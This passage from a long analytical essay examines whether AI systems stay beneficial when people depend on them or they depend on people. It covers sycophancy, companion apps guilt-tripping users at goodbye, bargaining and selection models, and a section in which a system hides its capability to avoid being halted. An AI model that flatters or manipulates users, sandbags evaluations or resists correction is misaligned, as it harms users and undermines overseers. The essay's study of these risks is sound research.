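A few months later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery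 in check. Some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the routine tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good.

Flattery can make people come back. In a live-chat experiment, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about half a point more likely to use it again. They also became about a point more convinced that they were in the right in a conflict, and half a point less likely to try to repair it. These are intentions, not behaviour. But if people act on them, flattery also damages their relationships with the people they might otherwise turn to, leaving them with worse alternatives to the chatbot.

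*Who's in Charge?* looked for a related problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It used AI models to flag conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe distortion of people's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A developer who trained a model on those ratings without checking them would be rewarding potentially harmful replies.

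Some of these conversations look like dependence. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent it with few changes, and came straight back for the next one. Some users later regretted sending messages the model had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". But the study doesn't treat losing a skill as harmful in itself. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation can still go where she wants.

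Among conversations that users rated, the flagged share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The models may have got worse, but it may also be that different people were leaving ratings or that users had come to trust the models with more personal matters. Anthropic also tested a model it had trained to score replies on how helpful, honest and harmless they were. It sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score, so replacing users' ratings with a developer's own standards may not remove the problem.

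### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Makers of companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertisements and in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and then send a farewell. They did this 200 times for each app and classified the replies by hand.

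Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. The figure was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none. Its maker is a public benefit corporation that designs it for mental health, and the app sold no premium extras at the time.

To see whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short conversation that ended in one of these ways and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

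| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time spent | Extra messages sent | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something left to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

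People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Those who got the hint were curious, and many of the others were annoyed or wanted to be polite. The hint kept people longest and didn't make them want to quit the app any more than they otherwise would. A company that tested different replies and kept the one that held people longest would therefore end up with the hint, even if nobody there meant to manipulate anyone. Clingy replies would be worse for the company, because they gain a minute of use but may lose a customer.

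The audit cannot show how the replies got into the apps. A developer may have written them into the instructions, or training may have rewarded them. On Character.ai and some of the others, users create the characters, so a character that hates goodbyes may just have been written as melodramatic. The difference between Flourish and the rest suggests that the maker's choices matter, but Flourish is only one app. Staying an extra minute and a half isn't dependence, since it doesn't change people's alternatives or what they would lose by leaving.

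Chen and Hiniker (2026) describe longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of the participants also shared parts of their conversations. Companions coaxed users into talking for longer, claimed to need their care, and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited people through online forums and contacted some who had posted about their experiences, so the interviews do not show how common such behaviour is.

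An AI companion that claims to need its user is imitating mutual dependence between people. The company needs the user's subscription, but the character would lose nothing if she left. If she believes the character needs her, she may stay out of a sense of duty that she would not feel towards a company.

### A month with a chatbot

People may stay on an app for another minute without coming to depend on it, so trials that last several weeks are more informative. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings, and showed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

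At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a scale of 0 to 100, and by the twentieth conversation this advantage had fallen to 4 points. But people with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and this gap grew during the month. They felt less understood as the weeks passed, and four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to anyone's mental or social health. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something they like less and less.

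The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may partly be what anyone feels when something ends. The differences are also small. What people talked about affected their reliance more than the model's warmth did. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters scored almost 9 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, while the warm and cold versions differed by 3 points.

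Because the advantage fades, a developer that asks people to rate a single conversation will choose a warm model and overestimate how much people will like it a month later. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that they had become more relationship-seeking by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. One would expect this trend if developers were training on short-term approval, but it doesn't prove that they were.

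*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a different result about warmth. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Among people who used it for the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were slightly less emotionally dependent at the end than those who typed. But the expressive-voice group also used it for longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with 4 for text, and people who used it for longer were more dependent. Comparing people with equal usage time leaves out any dependence the voice caused by keeping them talking for longer.

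The trial also does not show that longer use caused the dependence. The researchers assigned the chatbot's voice but not how long each person used it, and people who were already becoming dependent on the chatbot may have chosen to use it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot. Most participants began with very little emotional dependence, averaging 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5, and spent barely more time with the chatbot than the study required.

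Personal topics also had the opposite effect in this trial, where they were associated with slightly less dependence than conversations on topics of the user's choice. The trials may not conflict, since someone can follow a chatbot's advice without missing it. Fang and colleagues measured distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, while the reliance scores in the British trial covered things like wanting to discuss problems with it and acting on its advice.

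Other studies are more favourable to chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion, though the control group's loneliness also fell during the week. Someone who returns to a companion because it relieves her loneliness is getting a useful service, and this becomes fostered dependence only if the companion also makes other company harder to find.

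### Written rules about reliance

Developers have begun to write rules against encouraging dependence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when this is not in their real interest. It accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has told them to support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging emotional reliance.

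OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations and used an automated grader, so an outside test would be more convincing. The test also did not measure whether users became less dependent.

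Outsiders could easily repeat the farewell audit by saying goodbye to an assistant 200 times and counting how often it tries to keep them talking. De Freitas and colleagues audited only companion apps, so their figures don't show how general assistants would behave. A harder test would follow users for months and check whether they still had other people to turn to. That would require cooperation from both the users and the company.

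Regulators have some experience with businesses that exploit people's desire for companionship. Match Group, which owns dating apps, sent people notices of romantic interest to get them to subscribe. Chen and Hiniker cite a US Federal Trade Commission order that restricts Match's deceptive advertising and requires the company to make subscriptions easier to cancel. A similar cancellation rule would make companion apps easier to leave, but it would not help someone who stays because she thinks her companion would suffer without her.

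### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested so strongly that it soon brought the model back for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to its agreeable manner. OpenAI (2026) also gave a more practical explanation, that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

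On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. TechRadar reported a second wave of anger, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model stayed available to programmers who build it into their own software.

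Attachment therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. This weakly supports the premise that people are less likely to stop a system when they would lose more by doing so. The attached users did not control the computers that ran the model, and could influence OpenAI only by complaining or cancelling their subscriptions. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day. That figure understates how many were attached to it, since only paying subscribers had got it back, but it suggests that the company had little to lose by trying again to remove the model. OpenAI also believed that newer models had many of the features people liked in GPT-4o, which would have given its users a better alternative.

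The distress was real even though another model was immediately available. *From Reliance to Overreliance* likewise found that people who were used to a certain kind of attention from a companion could be hurt when its behaviour changed. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when the makers of Replika removed erotic role-play from the app. For people like these, a more capable replacement may be a poor alternative, so by Emerson's measure they can depend heavily on one particular model. Others may have preferred GPT-4o the way people prefer an old version of a program, and would have adjusted within days.

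OpenAI's interests also differed from anything GPT-4o could have wanted. A subscriber who complained but moved to a newer model was still a customer, so the company could profit from people's dependence on ChatGPT while retiring the model they had grown attached to. The protest would have been useful to a system that wanted to keep running, but it is no evidence that GPT-4o wanted to keep running or had tried to cause the protest. A model that learned to please people because they rewarded it would have inspired the same loyalty without knowing that anyone might switch it off. In some experiments, models have acted to keep themselves running, but Google DeepMind found that such results depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the goal.

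## Does being needed protect people?

OpenAI still needed its subscribers after it retired GPT-4o, so it had a reason to keep most of them satisfied. Butler hoped in 1863 that machines would treat people well for a similar reason. Economists and legal scholars have since made more careful versions of his argument, and Mohseni's bargaining model helps show when those arguments fail.

### Work for people when AI is better at everything

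Noah Smith (2024), an economics writer, argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that most people might still have well-paid work once AI does every task better than they do. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer gains by doing what it does best relative to the other things it could do. He describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

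Smith applies the principle to AI with invented figures. In one hour, an AI using a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour, and less than that in any other job. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and she sees patients, but less than $1,200 if the AI sees the patients instead. She therefore keeps her job, although the AI would produce five times as much value in it.

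This works only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Computing power does, because the world has a finite amount of it and a doctor can see a patient without it. Smith argues that cheaper computing would not change this, since a richer society would find more valuable uses for it. Energy is different, because people need it too. Suppose the energy that keeps the doctor fed and housed for an hour would earn $300 in a data centre. If she produces only $200 of value in that hour, the data centre's operator can outbid her for it.

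Smith accepts that AI could price people out of food and fuel in this way. He expects governments to prevent it by taxing AI's owners or limiting the resources they use. He also doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI, because chip factories are expensive and difficult to build. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that good jobs were possible but not certain, and he called for some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can use.

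Comparative advantage also implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains, as *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that pay for much human work could fall below what people need to live on. Smith expects a society made rich by AI to pay far more than $200 for a doctor's appointment, but that prediction does not follow from comparative advantage. He also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits.

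### Bargaining power and legal rights

Brynjolfsson (2022), an economist, writes more directly about power. He argues that people can insist on a share of what AI produces if it makes their work more valuable, but that they lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology if it replaces their work. He thinks developers, managers and policymakers have too much incentive to replace workers. On this view, people will stay needed only if somebody chooses to build AI that relies on their work.

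Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the danger of a fight. The law treats an AI system as its owner's property, so the owner may shut it down and replace it with one that has more useful goals. A system that can plan has reason to resist. They illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
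| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Courts could then enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and an attack would gain either side 5,000, then 1,667 trades are worth more than an attack. They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful, including a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian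 shares became more likely to vote for peace.

The count of 1,667 trades leaves out any preference for earlier gains. Salib and Goldstein expect that including one would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but that holds only for a very patient trader. If a trader values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is worth more. Trade is worth more only if the decline is below 0.06% per trade. The value could also decline because the AI needs people a little less each time.

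Even when trade is valuable, a side that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking first and nothing by waiting to trade. Legal rights could therefore make peace possible, but either side could still start a war out of fear. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful systems and accept that the most capable ones may not need anything from people.

### Better than no deal, but worse than before

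The arguments of Smith, Brynjolfsson, and Salib and Goldstein all depend on people having something to offer. Mohseni objects that people can have plenty to offer and still end up worse off than if AI had never existed.

Each family in a hypothetical village earns 100 a year from fishing in a lake. A factory opens on the shore, and its waste kills most of the fish, so a family that doesn't work there now earns 40. The factory needs workers and offers each family 60. The families accept because 60 is better than 40, and the factory gains too, but the families are worse off than they were before it came.

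The 100 is the families' no-interaction baseline, or how well they would do if the factory did not exist. The 40 is their disagreement point, or how well they do if bargaining fails, and it is all that bargaining guarantees them. Mohseni argues that an AI could similarly push people's disagreement point below their baseline, with or without violence. It could outbid them for land and energy, as in Smith's exception.

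### How much people's help must be worth

Mohseni's model divides one unit of resources between people and an AI. People's payoff depends on their share, *x*, and on how productive the resources are in their hands, *s*:

people's payoff = 1 − e^(−*sx*)

Before AI, people have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive when people use them, the share that leaves people as well off as before AI, *x_h*, is 1/5, or 0.2.

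People need at least a certain share, such as 0.05, to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI relies on. If they receive less, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction *θ* of its full level. An AI with *θ* = 0 can produce nothing without people, and one with *θ* = 1 loses no productivity when they are gone.

Now suppose the AI has no alignment, so it gives people resources only in return for their help. With their help, it has 1 − *x* of the resources and uses them at full productivity. Without it, the AI has all the resources but only a fraction *θ* of its productivity. It gains from the exchange only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*, so it will never leave people more than 1 − *θ*. Exchange can therefore make both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

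*θ* < 1 − the larger of *x_h* and the share that sustains human work

With the figures above, *θ* must be below 0.8. At *θ* = 0.7, the AI would still gain from leaving people 25% of the resources, which is more than the 20% they need. At *θ* = 0.85, it would leave them less than 15%, and they would be worse off than before AI.

The condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because doubling its capability doubles what it can produce both with people and without them. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much AI's supply of labour, chips and power still depends on people, as well as how capable AI is. Counting essential workers, as Cotra wants, would be a start.

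Comparative advantage implies that people add something to production, but to be protected they have to add more than the share they need. Smith's doctor shows how they can fail to. The AI produces $2,000 alone and $2,200 with her, so she adds about 9% of the total. If the whole economy were like this, *θ* would be about 0.91, and an AI with no alignment would leave people less than 9% of the resources. They would be worse off than before unless AI had made resources at least 11 times as productive for them.

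People may also be able to harm the AI. Mohseni uses *γ* for the harm they could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's maximum output. (Potapov's *γ* is a different quantity.) A fully independent AI would have reason to leave people as well off as before if *γ* were greater than *x_h*. People who could destroy 30% of its output could therefore protect their 20% share. But if the AI's output grew tenfold and the harm they could do stayed the same, *γ* would fall to 3%.

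This would no longer be mutualism, since the AI would do better if people did not exist. Mohseni still recommends preserving people's ability to harm an AI's interests, because it is the only leverage they would have over an AI that didn't need them. This advice may be dangerous, because under Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, fear of what people might do also gives an AI reason to attack first.

### Strong bargainers and replaceable suppliers

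When *θ* is low enough, some bargain would benefit both sides, but they may not choose it. Mohseni uses a standard solution by the mathematician John Nash, in which the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points. The solution can give more weight to the party with more bargaining power, for example because it is more patient, acts faster or can bind itself to a threat.

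Suppose the AI can produce nothing without people, but people would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed. In the model, if the two sides have equal bargaining power, people get about 36% of the resources, far more than the 20% they need. If the AI has almost all the bargaining power, they get about 8%. The AI could give them much more and still gain from their work, but people will accept 8%.

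Mohseni also considers a hypothetical transition in which an AI's independence and bargaining power rise together. A bargain that benefits both sides remains possible until *θ* reaches 0.67. But from about *θ* = 0.34, when the AI still needs people for most of what it produces, the actual bargain leaves them worse off than they were before AI.

Competition among suppliers weakens people's bargaining position further. Suppose a second village on the lake could staff the factory equally well, and its families would also earn 40 without a deal. If the first village asks for 80 per family, the second can ask for 70, and they will undercut each other until both ask for barely more than 40. This happens no matter how badly the factory needs workers. The villages could get more if they bargained together.

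AI's need for people therefore benefits mainly those whom nobody can undercut. TSMC is in a much better position than a replaceable mine worker. In Mohseni's computed example, 5% of the population controls the computing that an AI depends on. This group does better than before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about it, until *θ* passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to be highly aligned when *θ* is only 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict, but both assumptions are plausible. He therefore urges governments that want to control AI chips to ask who would benefit.

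Competition among AI systems would help people the way competition among villages helps the factory. Rival systems might bid for people's work until people received its full value. But that value is at most 1 − *θ*, so at *θ* = 0.9 bidding could get people at most a tenth of the resources. Copies of one model, or several systems run by one company, might not bid against each other.

### Promises made before independence

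People could try to settle the terms while AI still needs them. Suppose the factory pays each family 120 and wants the village's permission to install machines that will replace them. The machines would earn enough for the factory to pay each family 150 for life. But once the machines were running, the factory would have no reason to pay anything. The families foresee this and refuse permission, so both sides miss a bargain that would have made them richer.

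Mohseni expects the same problem when people can still halt the transition to independent AI. They will halt it if they expect to be worse off afterwards, even when the AI could have compensated them for letting it go ahead. A binding promise would solve this, but someone would have to enforce it against an AI that might later outthink them. People would also get worse terms if they waited until the AI was stronger. He recommends building ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still halt the transition.

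A moderately aligned AI may make this problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, people wastefully halt the transition in 65% of the situations he considers if the AI has no alignment, and in 86% if its alignment is 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. The better the AI treats people at first, the more they have to lose by letting it become independent. The waste disappears only when alignment is very close to 1.

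The contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose would not bind an AI for long after it stopped needing people, because it would gain little from further trade. A court could still protect people if it could enforce its rulings against a much stronger party. But Mohseni points out that the enforcer might then have to be another AI, and people's protection would depend on whether that AI cared about them.

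To halt at the right time, people must also know how capable the AI is. If they halt every system they find highly capable, a highly capable system benefits from seeming weaker. Suppose continuing is worth 50 to it and evaluators detect concealment 40% of the time. Hiding its ability gives it a 60% chance of continuing, which is worth 30, so it will hide its ability if doing so loses it less than 30 in other ways. An aligned system that values continuing has the same reason to hide its ability, so concealment would not show that a system was misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

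This last result assumes that highly capable systems are rare. If they were common, people would be suspicious of any system that seemed weak, and hiding would no longer be safe.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

An AI that neither needs nor fears people loses something with every resource it leaves them. It will leave them as well off as before only if it cares about them enough. Mohseni measures this alignment by *α*, the weight that the AI gives to people's payoff, and gives the remaining weight, 1 − *α*, to its own goal. Capability, *κ*, is how much the AI achieves with one unit of resources. Leaving people the share *x_h* costs the AI *κx_h* and gives people 0.63, so the AI accepts this only if

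*α* ≥ *κx_h* / (*κx_h* + 0.63)

With *x_h* = 0.2, an AI with capability 10 must have an alignment of at least 0.76, and one with capability 100 must have at least 0.97. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, these minimums would rise to 0.84 and 0.98.

These numbers depend on the units. If people's payoff ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the figure of 0.97 would become 0.76 without any change in the AI's behaviour, so no experiment could test whether a real system had reached 0.97. In any units, however, the required alignment in this example approaches 1 as capability grows.

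That trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. He assumes that the more capable an AI becomes, the more it gains from an extra unit of resources relative to people. An AI whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible might fit this description, since more computers would always help, but one that only has to keep a greenhouse at 20°C would not.

Growth could also reduce the share of resources that people need. Suppose capability rises from 10 to 100 while AI makes resources 50 times as productive for people, instead of five times. People then need only 2% of the resources, and the required alignment stays at 0.76. Mohseni accepts this, but he doubts that people's needs can keep shrinking as fast as an AI's uses for resources grow, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

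He tried about 16,000 combinations of parameter values to see how much the premise matters. The required alignment was 0.9 or more in about 42% of them when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and in none when it didn't. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities. But they suggest that anyone who thinks moderate alignment would be enough has the most reason to dispute the premise.

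AI's independence from people may not keep rising either. The doctor's 9% might never fall to zero, and people may find new tasks that AI needs them to do. Smith notes that digital marketing and dance therapy did not exist as jobs in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. But past machines always left some work for people, so this history is weak evidence about machines that could do all of it. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when such machines might sustain themselves.

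Treating AI as one party is also a simplification. Some systems may care about people and others may not, and Mohseni finds that those that don't may spread because they keep more resources for themselves. If AI systems remain tools, *α* measures how much the people who control them care about everyone else.

### An AI with no reason to harm people

In a 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. According to Mohseni, Barnett thinks satisfying people takes few resources if they care only about consumption, so an AI with a limited goal would gain little by taking what they have.

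Being needed can be dangerous. Salib and Goldstein mention Portuguese inquisitors who singled out the richest Jewish merchants to extort money from them. An AI that relied on engineers might likewise threaten them or stop them from leaving, whereas one with good robots would have no use for forced labour.

Mohseni agrees that an independent AI might leave people alone. If it can get everything it wants without affecting what people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails and are no worse off than before AI. Mutualism would still end, because neither side would benefit the other. People would become worse off only if the AI wanted their land, energy or materials, as an AI with an insatiable goal would.

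But people may also want to be able to correct an AI, which costs it something even if its goal is limited. Mohseni considers people who would not give up all control for any amount of consumption. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power leaves these people as well off as before only if

*α* ≥ *ρg* / (*ρg* + *c*)

Here *c* is the weight people put on control, *ρ* is the chance that they will use it to correct the AI, and *g* is how far the AI's goal is fulfilled, from 0 to 1. If *c* is 0.5 and the goal is completely fulfilled, the AI needs an alignment of about 0.17 when the chance of correction is 10%, and 0.5 when it is 50%. Better oversight therefore requires a more aligned AI, because the AI has more to lose by accepting correction. This threshold does not rise with capability, so Barnett may be right that an AI with a limited goal could be safe without near-perfect alignment. It would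 still need some alignment if people wanted to keep control.

### Horses and mitochondria

Butler's own example of a well-treated partner was the horse, which he chose before anyone had built a practical car or tractor. Once Americans had both, they stopped keeping most of their horses and mules. Smith points out that horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things and their food was getting cheaper. But horses took up urban land and people's time, which owners could use more profitably for something else. People still keep horses, mainly for entertainment, but far fewer.

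A more hopeful comparison comes from biology. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. They have survived inside a far larger and more complex cell, but that cell still needs them, and it has control over them because most of their genes have moved into its nucleus. Mohseni mentions *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria entirely after it acquired another way to do their essential work.

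Mohseni concludes that a much weaker partner survives either because the stronger one still needs it or because the stronger one controls its reproduction. People might survive under that kind of control, as farm animals do, but few would call that being treated well.

People have bargaining powers that horses and mitochondria lack. They can own the land and power stations that AI needs, and governments can limit how much of either it uses. Horses owned nothing and could not ban or tax the tractors that replaced them. Ownership and regulation may give people more time than horses had, provided people use these powers while they can still enforce the limits.

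## Does selection favour AI systems that treat their human suppliers well?

Mohseni's bargaining model mostly treats AI as a single party that chooses how much to leave for people. In practice, companies run many AI systems, copying some versions widely and dropping others. Helpful systems could therefore become more or less common even if no system chose how to treat people.

### Selection without a plan

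Selection can act on lineages of AI systems. A lineage is a family of systems that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or a training recipe, and that companies copy, change and retire together. If one lineage makes more money than another, its owner can buy more chips and run more copies, whether or not the systems have a goal of multiplying.

In a draft dated November 2026, Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to ask whether this process would produce the kindness Butler expected. Each copy in the model either spends all its resources on making more copies or spends part of its resources on a service to people, such as public health. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

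Giving resources to people slows a lineage's growth. Suppose two lineages start at the same size, and both earn enough to turn every two copies into three each cycle. If every copy in the first lineage gives a tenth of its resources to people each cycle, the second lineage will be almost three times as large as the first after ten cycles.

The people who received the help may repay it by building more power stations and chip factories, but the unhelpful lineage can buy the same electricity and chips. If the new factories let both lineages grow 20% faster, the unhelpful one will still be almost three times as large as the helpful one after ten cycles. Helping people therefore puts a lineage at a disadvantage even if neither can survive without them. Lo and Zhao prove that selection favours no helping at all when people treat helpful and unhelpful copies alike.

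### Helping as insurance

Selection can favour helpful lineages if people treat them better than unhelpful ones after a disaster. Copies that share weights, data centres or power supplies can all fail at once, perhaps because of a software flaw or a coordinated shutdown, and somebody then has to restore them. If people restore the helpful copies first, helping works like insurance, with a slight disadvantage in ordinary times and a large benefit after a failure.

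Suppose such a failure happens in 2% of cycles and helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources. People restore every helpful copy and no others, and no copy can restore itself. The table shows a lineage's size after 49 ordinary cycles and one failure, as a percentage of the size it would have reached in those 49 cycles without helping.

| Copies that help | Size after the failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
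| 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 7.4% |
| 40% | 5.4% |
| All | 0.6% |

In this example, selection favours a lineage in which a fifth of the copies help at any time. A lineage with no helpful copies grows fastest until the failure, which wipes it out. If every copy helps, people restore them all, but the lineage has already grown far less than the others. Because growth compounds from cycle to cycle, avoiding one enormous loss can make up for many small reductions in growth.

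This mixture requires copies of one lineage to act independently, which is doubtful when they share weights. Lo and Zhao also consider lineages whose copies all do the same thing in each cycle. Such a lineage cannot spread its risk, so selection favours either always helping or never helping. With the figures above, it would favour never helping once the copies' capacity to restore themselves passed about 0.6% of people's capacity to restore them.

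### Hedge, leakage and substitution

People are unlikely to judge perfectly which systems have helped them, and AI systems may learn to restore themselves. When copies act independently and people give no rewards in ordinary times, Lo and Zhao's formula for the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

favoured share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*h*/(2*s* − 1)

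These letters mean different things in Mohseni's and Potapov's models. Here, *p* is the chance of a shared failure in any cycle, and *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy uses to help. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. *h* is the lineage's capacity to repair itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to repair it. The formula applies when *s* is above one half, and a result below 0 means selection favours not helping at all.

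Lo and Zhao call *p*/*c* the hedge. It is larger when failures are common and helping takes few resources, as one would expect of insurance. Leakage is the loss from people's mistakes, since an unhelpful copy that people restore benefits without having helped. Substitution is the loss from self-repair, because a lineage that can recover by itself gains less from people's goodwill.

With a failure probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10, the hedge is 0.20. That is the whole answer if people never make mistakes and the lineage cannot repair itself. If its self-repair reaches a tenth of people's capacity, the favoured share falls to about half:

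0.20 − 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.102

Selection would no longer favour treating people well once the lineage could restore itself about a fifth as well as people could restore it.

Mistakes by people have a similar effect:

| Chance that people restore a helpful copy | Favoured share with no self-repair | Favoured share with self-repair at a tenth of people's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
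| 90% | 0.08 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

People can also reward helpful systems in ordinary times, for example by giving them more data, hardware or money. If people judged perfectly and the systems could not repair themselves, a reward worth 5% of a copy's resources would raise the favoured share from 0.20 to 0.40. A 10% reward would fully replace the resources used in helping, so selection would favour constant helping. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the helper's loss. The accuracy of people's rewards takes the place of relatedness.

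This is the most hopeful part of the model, since customers already pay for useful AI. But they usually pay for what a system does for them, which may do little for anyone else. A companion app that flatters its users could earn large rewards without giving people the kind of help the model is about.

### Paying for self-repair

The formula treats self-repair as free, so helping declines gradually as self-repair improves. In reality, a lineage's owner would have to pay for spare data centres or repair robots. Lo and Zhao find that helping ends abruptly when self-repair has a cost.

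In the example with perfect judgement, spending 1% of the lineage's resources on helping people leads them to restore 10% of its copies after a failure. If spending the same 1% on self-repair would restore only 9%, selection favours a lineage that spends 2% on helping people and nothing on self-repair. If it would restore 11%, selection favours the reverse. A small improvement in repair robots could therefore end helping completely. If people judged more accurately, repair technology would have to be better before the switch happened, but the switch would be just as sudden.

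A lineage can also outgrow people's ability to repair it. Suppose self-repair starts at a tenth of people's capacity, and the number of copies doubles while the number of technicians stays the same. Each copy then gets, on average, half as much human help. Even with no improvement in the technology, self-repair rises to a fifth of people's capacity, and the favoured share falls from 0.10 to almost nothing.

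Helping may disappear for good if the AI population can keep growing without people. If it can't, failures keep reducing the number of copies, and helping may return once there is enough human help for each remaining copy. The assumption that more copies means less help for each fits technicians who replace broken servers better than it fits programmers, because one software patch can repair every copy. In another part of their paper, Lo and Zhao treat repair as something all copies can share.

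### Why people may stop judging

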